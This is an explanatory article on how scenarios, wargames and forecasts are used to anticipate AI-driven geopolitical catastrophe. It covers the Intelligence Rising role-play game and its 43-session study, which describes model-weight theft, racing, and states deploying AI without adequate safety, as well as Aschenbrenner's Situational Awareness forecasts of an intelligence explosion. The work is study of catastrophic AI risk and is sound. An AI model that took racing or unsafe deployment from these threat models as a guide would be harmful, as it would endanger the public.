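# Games, scenarios and forecasts of AI-driven geopolitical catastrophe

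## How scenarios, games and forecasts are used to think ahead

Since 2017, researchers, think tanks and former employees of AI companies have tried to foresee how advanced artificial intelligence could upset relations between states or cause a catastrophe. Some write stories about the coming years, some collect probabilities from forecasters, and others run games in which people play presidents and chief executives and respond to each other's decisions. These methods are older than their use for AI. Prussian officers played wargames in the 1820s, American analysts adapted them to nuclear war in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made written scenarios famous in business after the oil crisis of 1973.

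Four terms recur in the work on AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, though some authors set a higher standard than others, which matters when comparing their predictions of when it will arrive. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans in virtually every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster and spend less on safety because others might win. Most of the exercises stem from the fear that states or companies will race towards AGI, neglect alignment, and end up in a war or with a system that nobody controls.

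### One theft, told three ways

A scenario describes a possible course of events, with or without a probability. A forecast is a claim about the future that includes a date or a probability and can turn out right or wrong. In a wargame, people play opposing actors and deal with the consequences of each other's decisions. RAND, the American research institute where much of this practice developed, notes that a game's results do not directly affect the real world.

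A rival state can steal a trained AI model by copying its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events.

A scenario about the theft might run like this. An intelligence service recruits an engineer at an American AI company, and over six weeks he copies the weights out in small pieces. The company notices in the seventh week but waits ten days to tell the government because it is about to raise money. By then the rival has the model running. The White House learns of this from an intercepted message and has to decide whether to sabotage the data centre. To write this scenario, the writer has to decide who notices the theft, when they notice, and who keeps quiet. Readers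 can then ask what rule would shorten the ten-day delay, even if they don't believe that any of this will happen.

A forecaster needs a question whose answer can be checked, such as "Will the US government publicly accuse a foreign state, before 1 January 2029, of copying the weights of a leading American model?" The question is about an accusation rather than the theft itself because a theft that nobody discovers can't be used to score a forecast. Suppose she gives a probability of 15 percent. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between her probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. She scores 0.02 if there is no accusation and 0.72 if there is one, and lower is better. One result proves little, since events with a 15 percent chance sometimes happen, but a record over many questions distinguishes skill from luck.

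In a game, the theft of an AI model's weights begins when the team playing the rival government gives the facilitator a written order to copy them. The facilitator decides, perhaps by rolling dice, whether the attempt succeeds and whether the American team finds out. The American players then have limited time to respond to what they know. The game's designers don't script this response, so the players may bargain, overreact or blame the wrong country.

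Many works mix the forms. A scenario with dates is also a set of forecasts, and readers will judge their accuracy even if the author didn't intend them as forecasts. A game usually starts from a written scenario, and the record of a session reads like a scenario too.

### Where the methods came from

In 1824 a Prussian officer, Georg von Reisswitz, showed the General Staff a wargame played on accurate army maps. Players wrote orders to an umpire, who moved the troops as he thought real troops would carry out those orders, hid from each side what it could not see, and used dice and casualty tables to settle combat. The rules made play slow, and in 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping most of them and letting an experienced umpire decide. Wargamers still argue over whether to rely on detailed rules or an umpire's judgment. Wargames could also lead planners to abandon a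 plan. Between the world wars, players at the US Naval War College kept losing when they tried to beat Japan by sailing a single fleet across the Pacific, and the navy learned that it would need bases along the way.

In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND applied the method to nuclear weapons, a subject with almost no history, and each built a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs both games from the archives. The mathematicians simplified the world to get inputs and outputs that game theory could handle. Their game led to nuclear war several times. In one session the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, occupied what was left of both countries. The social scientists built a freer and more realistic game, in which nobody ever used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison later recalled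 a "sense of crushing responsibility" in that game, and noted that people who called for bold policies in print turned cautious once they had to make the decisions.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* credits the restraint to realism, which engaged the players' emotions and with them their moral judgement. That may be right, but the two games differed in rules, players and purpose, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Two teams in the same institution, working on the same problem in the same years, got opposite answers from different designs, which is awkward for anyone interpreting the results of a wargame. The social scientists' version spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) claimed three benefits for RAND's political games, none of which was prediction: educating the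 players, testing a strategy before it is tried in reality, and turning up problems for research.

Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who later founded the Hudson Institute, did the same for written scenarios. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined them as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". He valued them because they counter the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present, and because they force analysts to work through details that abstract argument lets them skip. He also thought they could serve as artificial "case histories" where real cases were few. Critics objected that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead. Kahn replied that scenarios are not predictive devices, and that one unrealistic scenario does not discredit the method. This is a reasonable reply, but it also means that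 no event could count against the method. He acknowledged another limit more openly, which is that scenarios may be of little or no help with possibilities they leave out.

Shell took the idea of scenarios from Herman Kahn. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, the planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute in 1967. At the time, Shell planned with a computerised system that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right while the world stays the same, but fail at the big shifts, when a company most needs them.

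Wack instead separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, an observer knows that floods will reach the cities downstream within days. Wack's team looked for the same kind of certainty in oil by comparing each producing country's reserves with its ability to spend the income. No country had plenty of both, so those with the most oil had reason to leave it in the ground, while demand from Japan, Europe and the United States kept rising.

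In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The other assumed that enough oil would somehow appear, and the planners wrote it to show how much would have to go right. One version needed what they called three miracles. The first was a run of discoveries. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province about a 30 percent chance of yielding the necessary reserves, and thought there was only a very small chance that all of them would. If the finds were independent, the chance of success in three provinces would already be below 3 percent. The same arithmetic applies to any long scenario, since each added step makes the story richer but less likely.

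The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Wack's own account is more modest than the triumph of foresight that management writers have described ever since. He says the planners had the date wrong by about two years, and no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that a planner's real task is to change how managers see the world. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review likewise holds that Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. *Ghost in a Shell* treats the success story as partly myth, and the scenarios as tools of influence that Shell also took to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Wack confirms that the company briefed the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. A scenario can be used to inform and to lobby at the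 same time, so it helps to know who wrote it and for whom.

### How large a game is, and who judges the moves

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort wargames into three sizes. Games that take longer to plan and play can produce finer detail, but organizers can't run them as often.

| Form | Playing time | Preparation and staff | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game | One to two hours | Least of the three; works well online | Players read a prompt, answer questions and explain their choices |
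| Tabletop exercise | Some hours | More preparation; often a single facilitator | Players discuss and act within a scenario that changes with their decisions |
| Full-scale wargame | Several days, sometimes over a week | Months to a year or more; many umpires, facilitators and note-takers | Players work through complex interactions in fine detail |

Choices in a decision game usually have no consequences. The other two forms need adjudication, which means deciding what a player's action brings about, using rules, dice or judgement. The simplest method is to let the facilitator decide. When the rival government's team tries to steal the weights, for example, the facilitator considers how well such companies guard their data and announces the result. This is quick and can handle moves nobody foresaw, but the result depends on one person's beliefs.

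A matrix imposes more structure. The facilitator compares the resources committed by the attackers and the defenders, then reads the result, or the odds, from a grid. Players can see why they lost, though they can also dispute the grid, because its author had to guess in advance what makes a theft succeed. If players might distrust the facilitator, organisers can appoint a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. A white cell for the stolen-model game might include a security engineer and a former intelligence officer. This adds knowledge and some independence but requires more of experts' time.

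### What a game can yield

In work from 2020 that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in wargame design, described four kinds of game that can inform policy. A system exploration game is used to draw out how experts understand a problem and how they think it may develop. With the stolen model, engineers, diplomats and spies would play through the aftermath, and the sponsor would learn who depends on whom and where the experts disagree. In an alternative conditions game, the designers vary the circumstances and compare the players' decisions. They might run the theft several times with the newest model and several times with a year-old one, to see whether the American team escalates only when the newest model is stolen. Each version needs several runs because two single sessions could differ merely because the players did.

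In an innovation game, players look for options that break with current policy, such as a response to the theft other than retaliation or silence. In an evaluation game, the organisers judge the players' actions against a standard, such as the plan's requirement that officials warn their allies within a day.

According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions in a wargame tend to produce topics for later analysis, while narrow ones produce more specific hypotheses that still need testing by other means. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford that is building an open archive of wargames, says games can show how and why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen in a crisis. It recommends looking for patterns across many games.

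Teaching is a fifth use, which an article in the online national security publication Lawfare lists alongside exploration and analysis. A teaching game succeeds if the players learn something. Its organisers accept whoever wants to learn, and may steer the story towards the lesson. Many games about AI are teaching games, so they are weak evidence of how real governments would behave, even when the same stories keep coming up.

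### Why AI invites these methods

No state has yet gone through the kind of AI catastrophe these authors fear, so nobody can work out from past cases how often a race ends in war. Kahn meant his artificial case histories for that situation. There are also few actors who matter, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute partly to the enormous computing power that leading systems require. One room can therefore hold stand-ins for most of the important decision-makers.

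*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) argues for games in particular. It takes three conditions that favour games from the policy scholar Edward Parson: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, nobody knows the full range of choices, and large organisations may have to work together. It adds two from the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, which are conflict between the decision-makers and the expectation of large change. When only small changes are likely, an analyst can extend the existing trend instead of running a game. AI policy meets all five conditions. The paper also cites experiments in which role-players predicted real decisions better than unaided experts did.

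The lack of past cases is also a problem for games. Reisswitz's umpire could look up the effect of a volley in tables drawn from the Napoleonic Wars, but a facilitator has no such tables for what happens when one side switches on a superintelligence. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results in their free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They try to counter this with a debrief straight after play, in which the facilitator reveals all hidden information and the players record which rulings they think were wrong.

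## Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which governments and technology companies compete to build advanced AI. Its first version was the free-form games whose results depended so heavily on the facilitator's beliefs. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed it, and AI company staff, insurers, students and think-tank researchers have played it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published a study of 43 sessions in the journal Futures in 2025, and they describe it as the first to report results from games about the future of AI.

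### From free play to written rules

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*. Avin developed the exercise over the next two years with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

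By early 2020 Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events for groups of 3 to 70 people. Players chose their own roles, from defence ministers to campaigners, and could try anything they had time for. They were asked to be realistic but not too cautious. About one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening in reality. One session, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent and a universal basic income. Someone had built AGI, and insiders' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

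That freedom produced a different story each time, which made patterns hard to find. In September 2019 the designers spent five days in Oxford writing a structured version, with fixed teams, scores and dice. They revised it in 2020 after trying it out, then again when the pandemic forced them online. When in-person games resumed in 2022, the designers kept the online rules, and participants played from laptops and phones. Facilitators found that players in the same room paid more attention and had more creative ideas, but the facilitators saw no direct effect on how the stories went.

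### How a turn works

Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the US government, the Chinese government, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese company such as Tencent or Baidu. Each team has scores for soft power (influence over opinion, talent and law), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. A shared score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10.

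A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team gets two policy actions, which can be anything its players can describe, from a research treaty to a naval blockade. Players have to prioritize, because a president who uses both actions on re-election has none left for AI safety. At least one of the two must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game. The facilitator resolves secret actions privately with the team concerned.

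In an invented example of a turn, the American government publicly offers visas to AI researchers and secretly orders a break-in at Tencent. Alphabet publicly signs an agreement to stop research on more capable systems, then secretly continues it. The facilitator rolls dice to decide whether the break-in succeeds, tells the Americans in a private call that it did, and announces the visas and the agreement to everyone. China then bargains over an agreement that Alphabet is already breaking, and Tencent doesn't know that the Americans have stolen its secrets.

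Besides taking its two actions, every team assigns its researchers, which the game calls "talent", to either basic research or products. The slides describe rolls of six-sided dice on which a 5 or a 6 counts as success. In the 2019 rules, each unit of talent on a project added a die. If one success were enough for a breakthrough, one unit would give a 33 percent chance, three units 70 percent and five units 87 percent. These odds help explain why players put so much effort into recruiting and poaching researchers.

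Research moves along a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock others. The version used in the 43 games has two lanes, each with four levels. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. On a sample card from the first level, a general language model earns its team another unit of talent, a product built on it adds to the budget, and automated propaganda adds soft power. Successful research therefore gives a team more resources for further research. Advances also create "concerns", such as disinformation or lost jobs, which reduce global stability unless players use actions to deal with them.

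The United States holds an election every second turn. The facilitator rolls dice for the result, taking into account the economy, unrest and foreign interference.

At the fourth level, teams can build what Gruetzemacher and his co-author Jess Whittlestone call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The game includes two kinds: AGI, which here means a system that acts on its own to pursue goals, and Comprehensive AI Services, the engineer Eric Drexler's term for a collection of specialised systems that together do what a general one could. A team wins by developing either kind safely, or by raising one of its powers three points above the next highest and keeping the lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone deploys radically transformative AI without enough safety work.

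### The final roll

A dice roll usually determines whether the deployed system is safe. Safety research during the game improves the odds. Facilitators varied somewhat in how they judged the safety of an advanced system. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone.

The danger grows quickly with the number of deployers. Suppose, with odds invented for this example, that each system has a 0.7 chance of being safe and that the rolls are independent. The chance of a good ending is then 0.7 with one deployer, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with two, and about 0.34 with three. For two deployers to have a 0.7 chance of a good ending, each system would need about a 0.84 chance of being safe. If two companies relied on the same safety research, their systems might fail together, and the chance of a good ending would be between 0.49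 and 0.7.

The same invented odds show why a careful team might still deploy. Suppose Tencent is certain to deploy and Alphabet has to decide whether to do the same. If Alphabet holds back, the chance of a good ending stays at 0.7, but Tencent wins alone. If Alphabet deploys too, the chance falls to 0.49, but the two share the victory. Let a shared victory be worth 1 to Alphabet's players, a ruined world 0, and a safe world in which only Tencent wins *v*, somewhere in between. Deploying looks better to them when 0.49 is greater than 0.7 × *v*, or when *v* is below 0.7. So they hold back if they think a Tencent victory is nearly as good as a shared one, but deploy if they think it is half as good, which cuts everyone's chance of survival by 21 percentage points.

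In this example, a team has more reason to wait if it is less afraid of its rival winning. Running the game led Gruetzemacher and colleagues to a similar view. They concluded that when one system is likely to dominate, an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states is critical, because a state that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack or rush. They also doubt that anyone could enforce such an agreement. If China built the technology first after promising to let Western states develop their own, something would have to stop it from breaking that promise.

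### Forty-three games, as three facilitators remember them

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours of play. Avin ran 20, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recounting the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes, such as espionage or military threats, had featured, but this was done for 17 games. The facilitators also had reports, written for clients, on about a quarter of the games.

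Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run the games, gave each of the three facilitators his own old forms to refresh his memory. Each facilitator then separately listed his answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines recurred, and how his views had changed. In a joint session led by Saeri, the three grouped these answers on a virtual board. The results are therefore the considered impressions of three experienced people, with frequency described in phrases like "often" and "in quite a few games" instead of counts.

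### What players kept doing

From early in the game, governments and companies used cyber power to read or sabotage each other's research, and governments also bribed employees. The facilitators found it surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in research later in the game while the other led in cyber power. The second bloc could then steal what the first had built. Some teams anticipated this and pooled their cyber power in defence, but an attacker with lucky dice rolls could still succeed. A theft on the last turn could give both sides the same technology at once, and sometimes both then deployed it.

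Players also lied to each other. In most games, most teams publicly condemned what they were secretly doing. American companies acted without their government's knowledge far more often than Chinese companies did. The facilitators noticed that building up armies destabilized games less than building up cyber power, perhaps because an army's growth is easy to see.

The teams divided along national lines. Facilitators introduced the Chinese government and its company as separate teams, but their players spent most turns at the same table making joint plans. American companies wanted favourable regulation in return for cooperating with their government, and in quite a few games they agreed to build autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. Late in the game, China often nationalised its company. The American government more often settled for a public-private partnership, in which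 the companies usually kept the final decision on deployment.

In quite a few games, the losing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from getting radically transformative AI. Some of these attacks were cyberattacks and others were military, and a few games escalated to nuclear weapons. War never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave whoever could still deploy AI a reason to hurry. The facilitators say their fear of an AI race ending in war grew considerably over the years, because a state that expects its rival to dominate it permanently may feel justified in striking first.

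Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the technology jointly. The facilitator could then privately ask each party whether it was complying, and made cheating easier if the players had put little work into verification. Usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. Agreements drafted in the last minutes did no better and often ended in cyber or military conflict.

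In around a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize the factories where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. American companies fell behind as a result, sometimes badly, but AI development continued, so the facilitators list Taiwan as a frequent theme that rarely settled the outcome. They may have understated the damage, because the games assumed that TSMC's Arizona factories would be producing by 2026 or 2027, and by the time the study appeared the expected date was 2028.

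Governments mostly reacted to harm that had already happened. Some government players were still working on disinformation and data rules while companies were automating large parts of the workforce or were close to building radically transformative AI. Other governments took strong action on safety in the first turns but then moved on to other goals. By the fourth turn, global stability had typically dropped from 7 to 2 or 3.

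American elections added to the instability. The US team used actions to win them, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually broke agreements that other states had relied on. The damage depended on how the players portrayed the new president. Gruetzemacher repeated the point in an interview for Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), six weeks into Donald Trump's second term, and added that the outlook for responsible development was "really not looking good at the moment".

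### No team waited at the end

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the option to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of these players knew the case for caution well, and those playing companies had often spent much of the session explaining the importance of safety to governments. Near the end, the same companies put most of their research effort into capability, then hurried to fill the gaps in safety or tried to get governments to pay for safety work.

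In some games, players agreed to pause development before anyone reached AGI or Comprehensive AI Services, and used the time to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators say such pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they consider them perhaps less realistic than other moves. No team ever held back a system it already had for fear that it was unsafe.

The games that went well all involved coordination between states. Players set aside the rivalry built into their roles, shared findings, worked together on safety research or agreed on rules that applied to everyone. Their chances were best when they recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over several game years and then signed treaties with strict verification. In almost every game at least one team championed safety, occasionally just to gain soft power. This helped but did not guarantee a good outcome. Even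 when a treaty held until the end, the facilitator usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI system was safe.

### How much of this the designers put in

The three facilitators designed the game, judged the moves, supplied the recollections and wrote the paper with Saeri. The paper lists this among its limitations. When a facilitator ruled that a cyberattack succeeded, his ruling later became evidence of how AI races go. The three also exchanged lessons throughout, so their agreement counts for less than that of three independent witnesses. There is no form for 26 of the 43 games, and people tend to remember dramatic endings better than dull ones. An outside observer who recorded the outcomes could have settled how often treaties failed or how many games ended well.

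Some of the patterns follow closely from the rules, as the table shows.

| Pattern in the games | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | Companies advance and create concerns unless governments act early |
| Players compete for researchers and power | More talent speeds up research; a three-point lead in one power can win the game |
| The United States nationalises companies less than China does | American attempts face extra checks that stand for Congress and the courts |
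| Elections disrupt American policy | The US team faces one every second turn |
| Stolen research overturns the race | Teams have cyber power, secret actions and a technology tree with cyber weapons |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about the first of these. They built the game so that companies would race ahead of passive governments. Players in government could propose any policy they liked, but they seldom broke out of the pattern. This is a finding about the players, but it doesn't establish that real governments will be too slow, because those have ministries and more than half an hour to think.

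Players raced even before the designers wrote victory conditions into the online version in 2020, so those conditions are not the only cause. In almost every earlier game, Avin and colleagues saw players put all the resources they could spare into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had done harm. Alliances, however, changed over time. The first structured games produced stable partnerships of many kinds, including between governments and between the heads of rival AI laboratories. Only later did players usually divide by nation. New rules, different players and worsening relations between Washington and Beijing could each explain the change, and the study does not distinguish between them.

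The choice of players also affects the findings, though not all in the same direction. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain and 7 in the United States, 8 were fully remote, and only one was held outside Europe and North America, in Singapore. At least 39 included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games were at effective altruism events, and many people in that movement worry about catastrophic AI risk. With such players, it is unsurprising that nearly every game had a champion of safety. It is harder to explain the absence of any delay at the end by the choice of players, since people like these should have been more willing to wait than most.

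The game's format is another possible explanation. The final roll is the climax of a four-hour session, a team that waits may lose the chance to a rival, and the players don't have to live with the outcome. At RAND in the 1950s, players in the realistic version of the Cold War Game became cautious once they had to make the decisions. Intelligence Rising, by contrast, adds dice and a way to win, and its facilitators call it implicitly zero-sum. It is therefore uncertain how a real company would behave at that moment, but caring about AI safety was not enough to make these players stop.

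The results about China need the most caution because they may reflect how Western players imagine the Chinese government more than how it would act. Teams playing the Chinese government usually put more effort into safety than American teams and were more predictable. Partly for this reason, the facilitators, who stress their commitment to Western values, became more accepting over the years of the idea that China might win an AI race, provided that Western states kept their independence. But the players were mostly American and European, and they were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. Even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

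The small number of teams leaves out much of the real industry. The designers chose large companies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that smaller ones came to build many of the best systems. They also found it hard to model companies that give their models away, such as Meta and France's Mistral. When the game was still free-form, they tried adding teams that had neither advanced AI research nor the power to regulate AI, and found that these teams changed little. That supports the four-team design, though the same facilitators judged what the extra teams could achieve.

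### A teaching game that got the speed right

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise designed mainly for teaching, which can also be used to explore plausible futures. CSER lists three purposes for the game: to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy staff and students; to teach the main lessons of AI governance research; and to let researchers study how these groups think. The first purpose conflicts with the third, because a game meant to make a danger feel plausible is a poor way to find out how plausible it is.

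The game seems to work as a teaching tool. Facilitators saw players arrive with firm views about the pace of AI and leave less certain. Discussion typically moved during a session from privacy and biased algorithms to catastrophe. Players learned how easily other people's goals can wreck a sensible plan, and many came to take computer security and the supply of chips more seriously. Players often resisted the scenario in which a single company grows so rich that it takes control of the future. The facilitators cite the East India Company as a precedent and suspect that players failed to imagine such an outcome, but allow that they may have judged the market correctly. These observations rest on impressions during and just after play. A separate study, still under way when the paper appeared, uses surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence on players more rigorously.

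In 2019 the game's designers set the pace of AI progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to consider that change might come sooner than expected, and a short timeline also kept world politics recognisable. The 2020 paper listed the speed as a limitation, and facilitators warned players about it at every debrief. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found, "to our chagrin", that the faster pace had been more accurate than their real expectations.

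The designers do not compare the technology tree with events card by card, so it is hard to say how accurate it was. Their admission is still credible because it counts against their own judgement as forecasters. It also suggests that people can use such games to rehearse a future they consider too fast, and be less surprised if it arrives. Getting the speed right does not confirm the game's other assumptions. The designers failed to foresee which companies would lead, and a correct pace of research is little evidence of whether a losing state would attack.

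### Changes since the 43 games

CSER lists five versions of the game, including an educational board game and free-form role-plays for large groups and for senior decision-makers. In 2024 the contributors transferred the rights to Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity founded two years earlier to run the game. The team has trained more facilitators since 2023, which should eventually make the results depend less on three people's judgement.

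By March 2025, according to Axios, the company teams could be OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with Google as an extra team for larger groups. This goes some way towards correcting the earlier focus on established giants. A full session took four to five hours and a cut-down one about three. Gruetzemacher said attempts to make it shorter had failed. He wanted to run it for officials in Washington, especially in the Trump administration, and to present coordination on AI development to them as a matter of national security. (The 2026 documentary of the same name follows a different set of players, in a wargame that British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) credits to the AI entrepreneur Marc Warner.)

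The most important change to the rules came in 2023, when the designers added a "policy tree". It sets out policies for governing advanced AI that scholars have developed in recent years, much as the technology tree sets out research advances. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their study, and the team does not appear to have published results from them. A comparison would be valuable because, in the 43 games studied, government players had to devise regulation from scratch while companies picked their next advance from a chart. If governments with a policy tree act earlier and keep the world more stable, then part of the slowness that the facilitators observed came from the design of the game.

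## Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project

In Intelligence Rising, the American government usually left companies to decide when to deploy their AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, instead forecast in *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of the leading laboratories and build superintelligence as a national defence project.

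Aschenbrenner argues that existing trends lead to AGI around 2027, and that AGI will then automate AI research and produce superintelligence within a year or a few years. In his view, superintelligence will give its owner military dominance, and American laboratories guard their secrets so badly that China can steal them. He expects the government to take over once it understands this. He bases the AGI date largely on measurements, and the government takeover largely on an analogy with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

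### Counting in powers of ten

In the first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Over the previous 15 years, the computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. Better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. The two gains multiply, so what he calls "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years.

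His headline figure is ten times higher. He expects about five orders, or 100,000-fold, by the end of 2027.

| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years at the trend rates | Aschenbrenner's range to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 4 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

The extra order of magnitude comes from Aschenbrenner's expectation that investment will grow faster than the trend, with a computing cluster that costs more than $100 billion. He counts four years, but he notes that OpenAI reported finishing GPT-4's main training in 2022, about five years before the end of 2027. Over five years, the trend rates alone would give five orders.

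Aschenbrenner translates these numbers into abilities by looking at the previous jump. He compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He argues that another jump of that size would probably produce models that outperform people with doctorates. This step is weaker than the arithmetic because a model's ability can't be measured in school years. Aschenbrenner concedes that the analogy is highly imperfect, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned both the comparison and the extrapolation from it.

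Aschenbrenner adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks that required a model to act on its own. The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5 percent of the time. The version OpenAI released reached 20 percent, and further training, tools and supporting software brought it to nearly 40 percent.

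He expected a large gain from letting models think for longer. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use productively equal a few minutes of thought, and millions of tokens would equal months. He suggested that 10,000 times more thinking might help as much as 1,000 times more training, though he took this ratio from a study of the board game Hex. Longer thinking and the ability to use a computer would together turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that could complete projects lasting weeks.

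Aschenbrenner counts a system as AGI once it can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This is a lower standard than matching people at every intellectual task, but he expects such a system to be able to do nearly all jobs people can do remotely.

The trends could also stall, most likely because developers were running out of training text, a problem Aschenbrenner himself describes. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, while a large copy of the public web held perhaps 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out", but bet that laboratories would find ways for models to learn more from less text. His precedent was AlphaGo, a program that first imitated human Go players and then surpassed them by playing against itself.

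Aschenbrenner expects AGI either this decade or perhaps not for a long time, because companies can raise spending on a model from a million dollars to a hundred billion only once. The next few increases would exceed what even large economies can afford. Progress since then has made much of the case for a stall outdated. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Philipp Dubach finds the predictions tied to specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

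### A decade of research in a year

The second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, is about an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Aschenbrenner calculates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers. Human researchers improve algorithms by half an order of magnitude a year, so they need a decade to improve them by five orders. Automated researchers working ten times as fast would need one year. He considers this estimate cautious because it assumes only a tenfold gain in speed from roughly a million times more research effort.

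One objection is that 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments. Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the best version of this objection. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet they contribute little to the leading models, presumably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on other problems and could not see the laboratories' unpublished results. He also argues that automated researchers would waste less computing power. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

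Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms became 100 times more efficient in four years while the research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If that ratio held, each round of progress would produce more than enough automated research effort for the next. But the figures are rough, and going from hundreds of researchers to 100 million is far outside the range of the data behind them.

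Aschenbrenner allows for a slower version in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 times in 2027 or 2028, and 10 times or more in 2028 or 2029. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later examined the question with a simple economic model, and likewise argues that automated researchers would soon far outnumber the leading human ones and greatly speed up progress.

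### Why a short lead would matter

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner's main example of the military advantage from a technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military invention into less than ten years. At that pace, each year would bring at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage.

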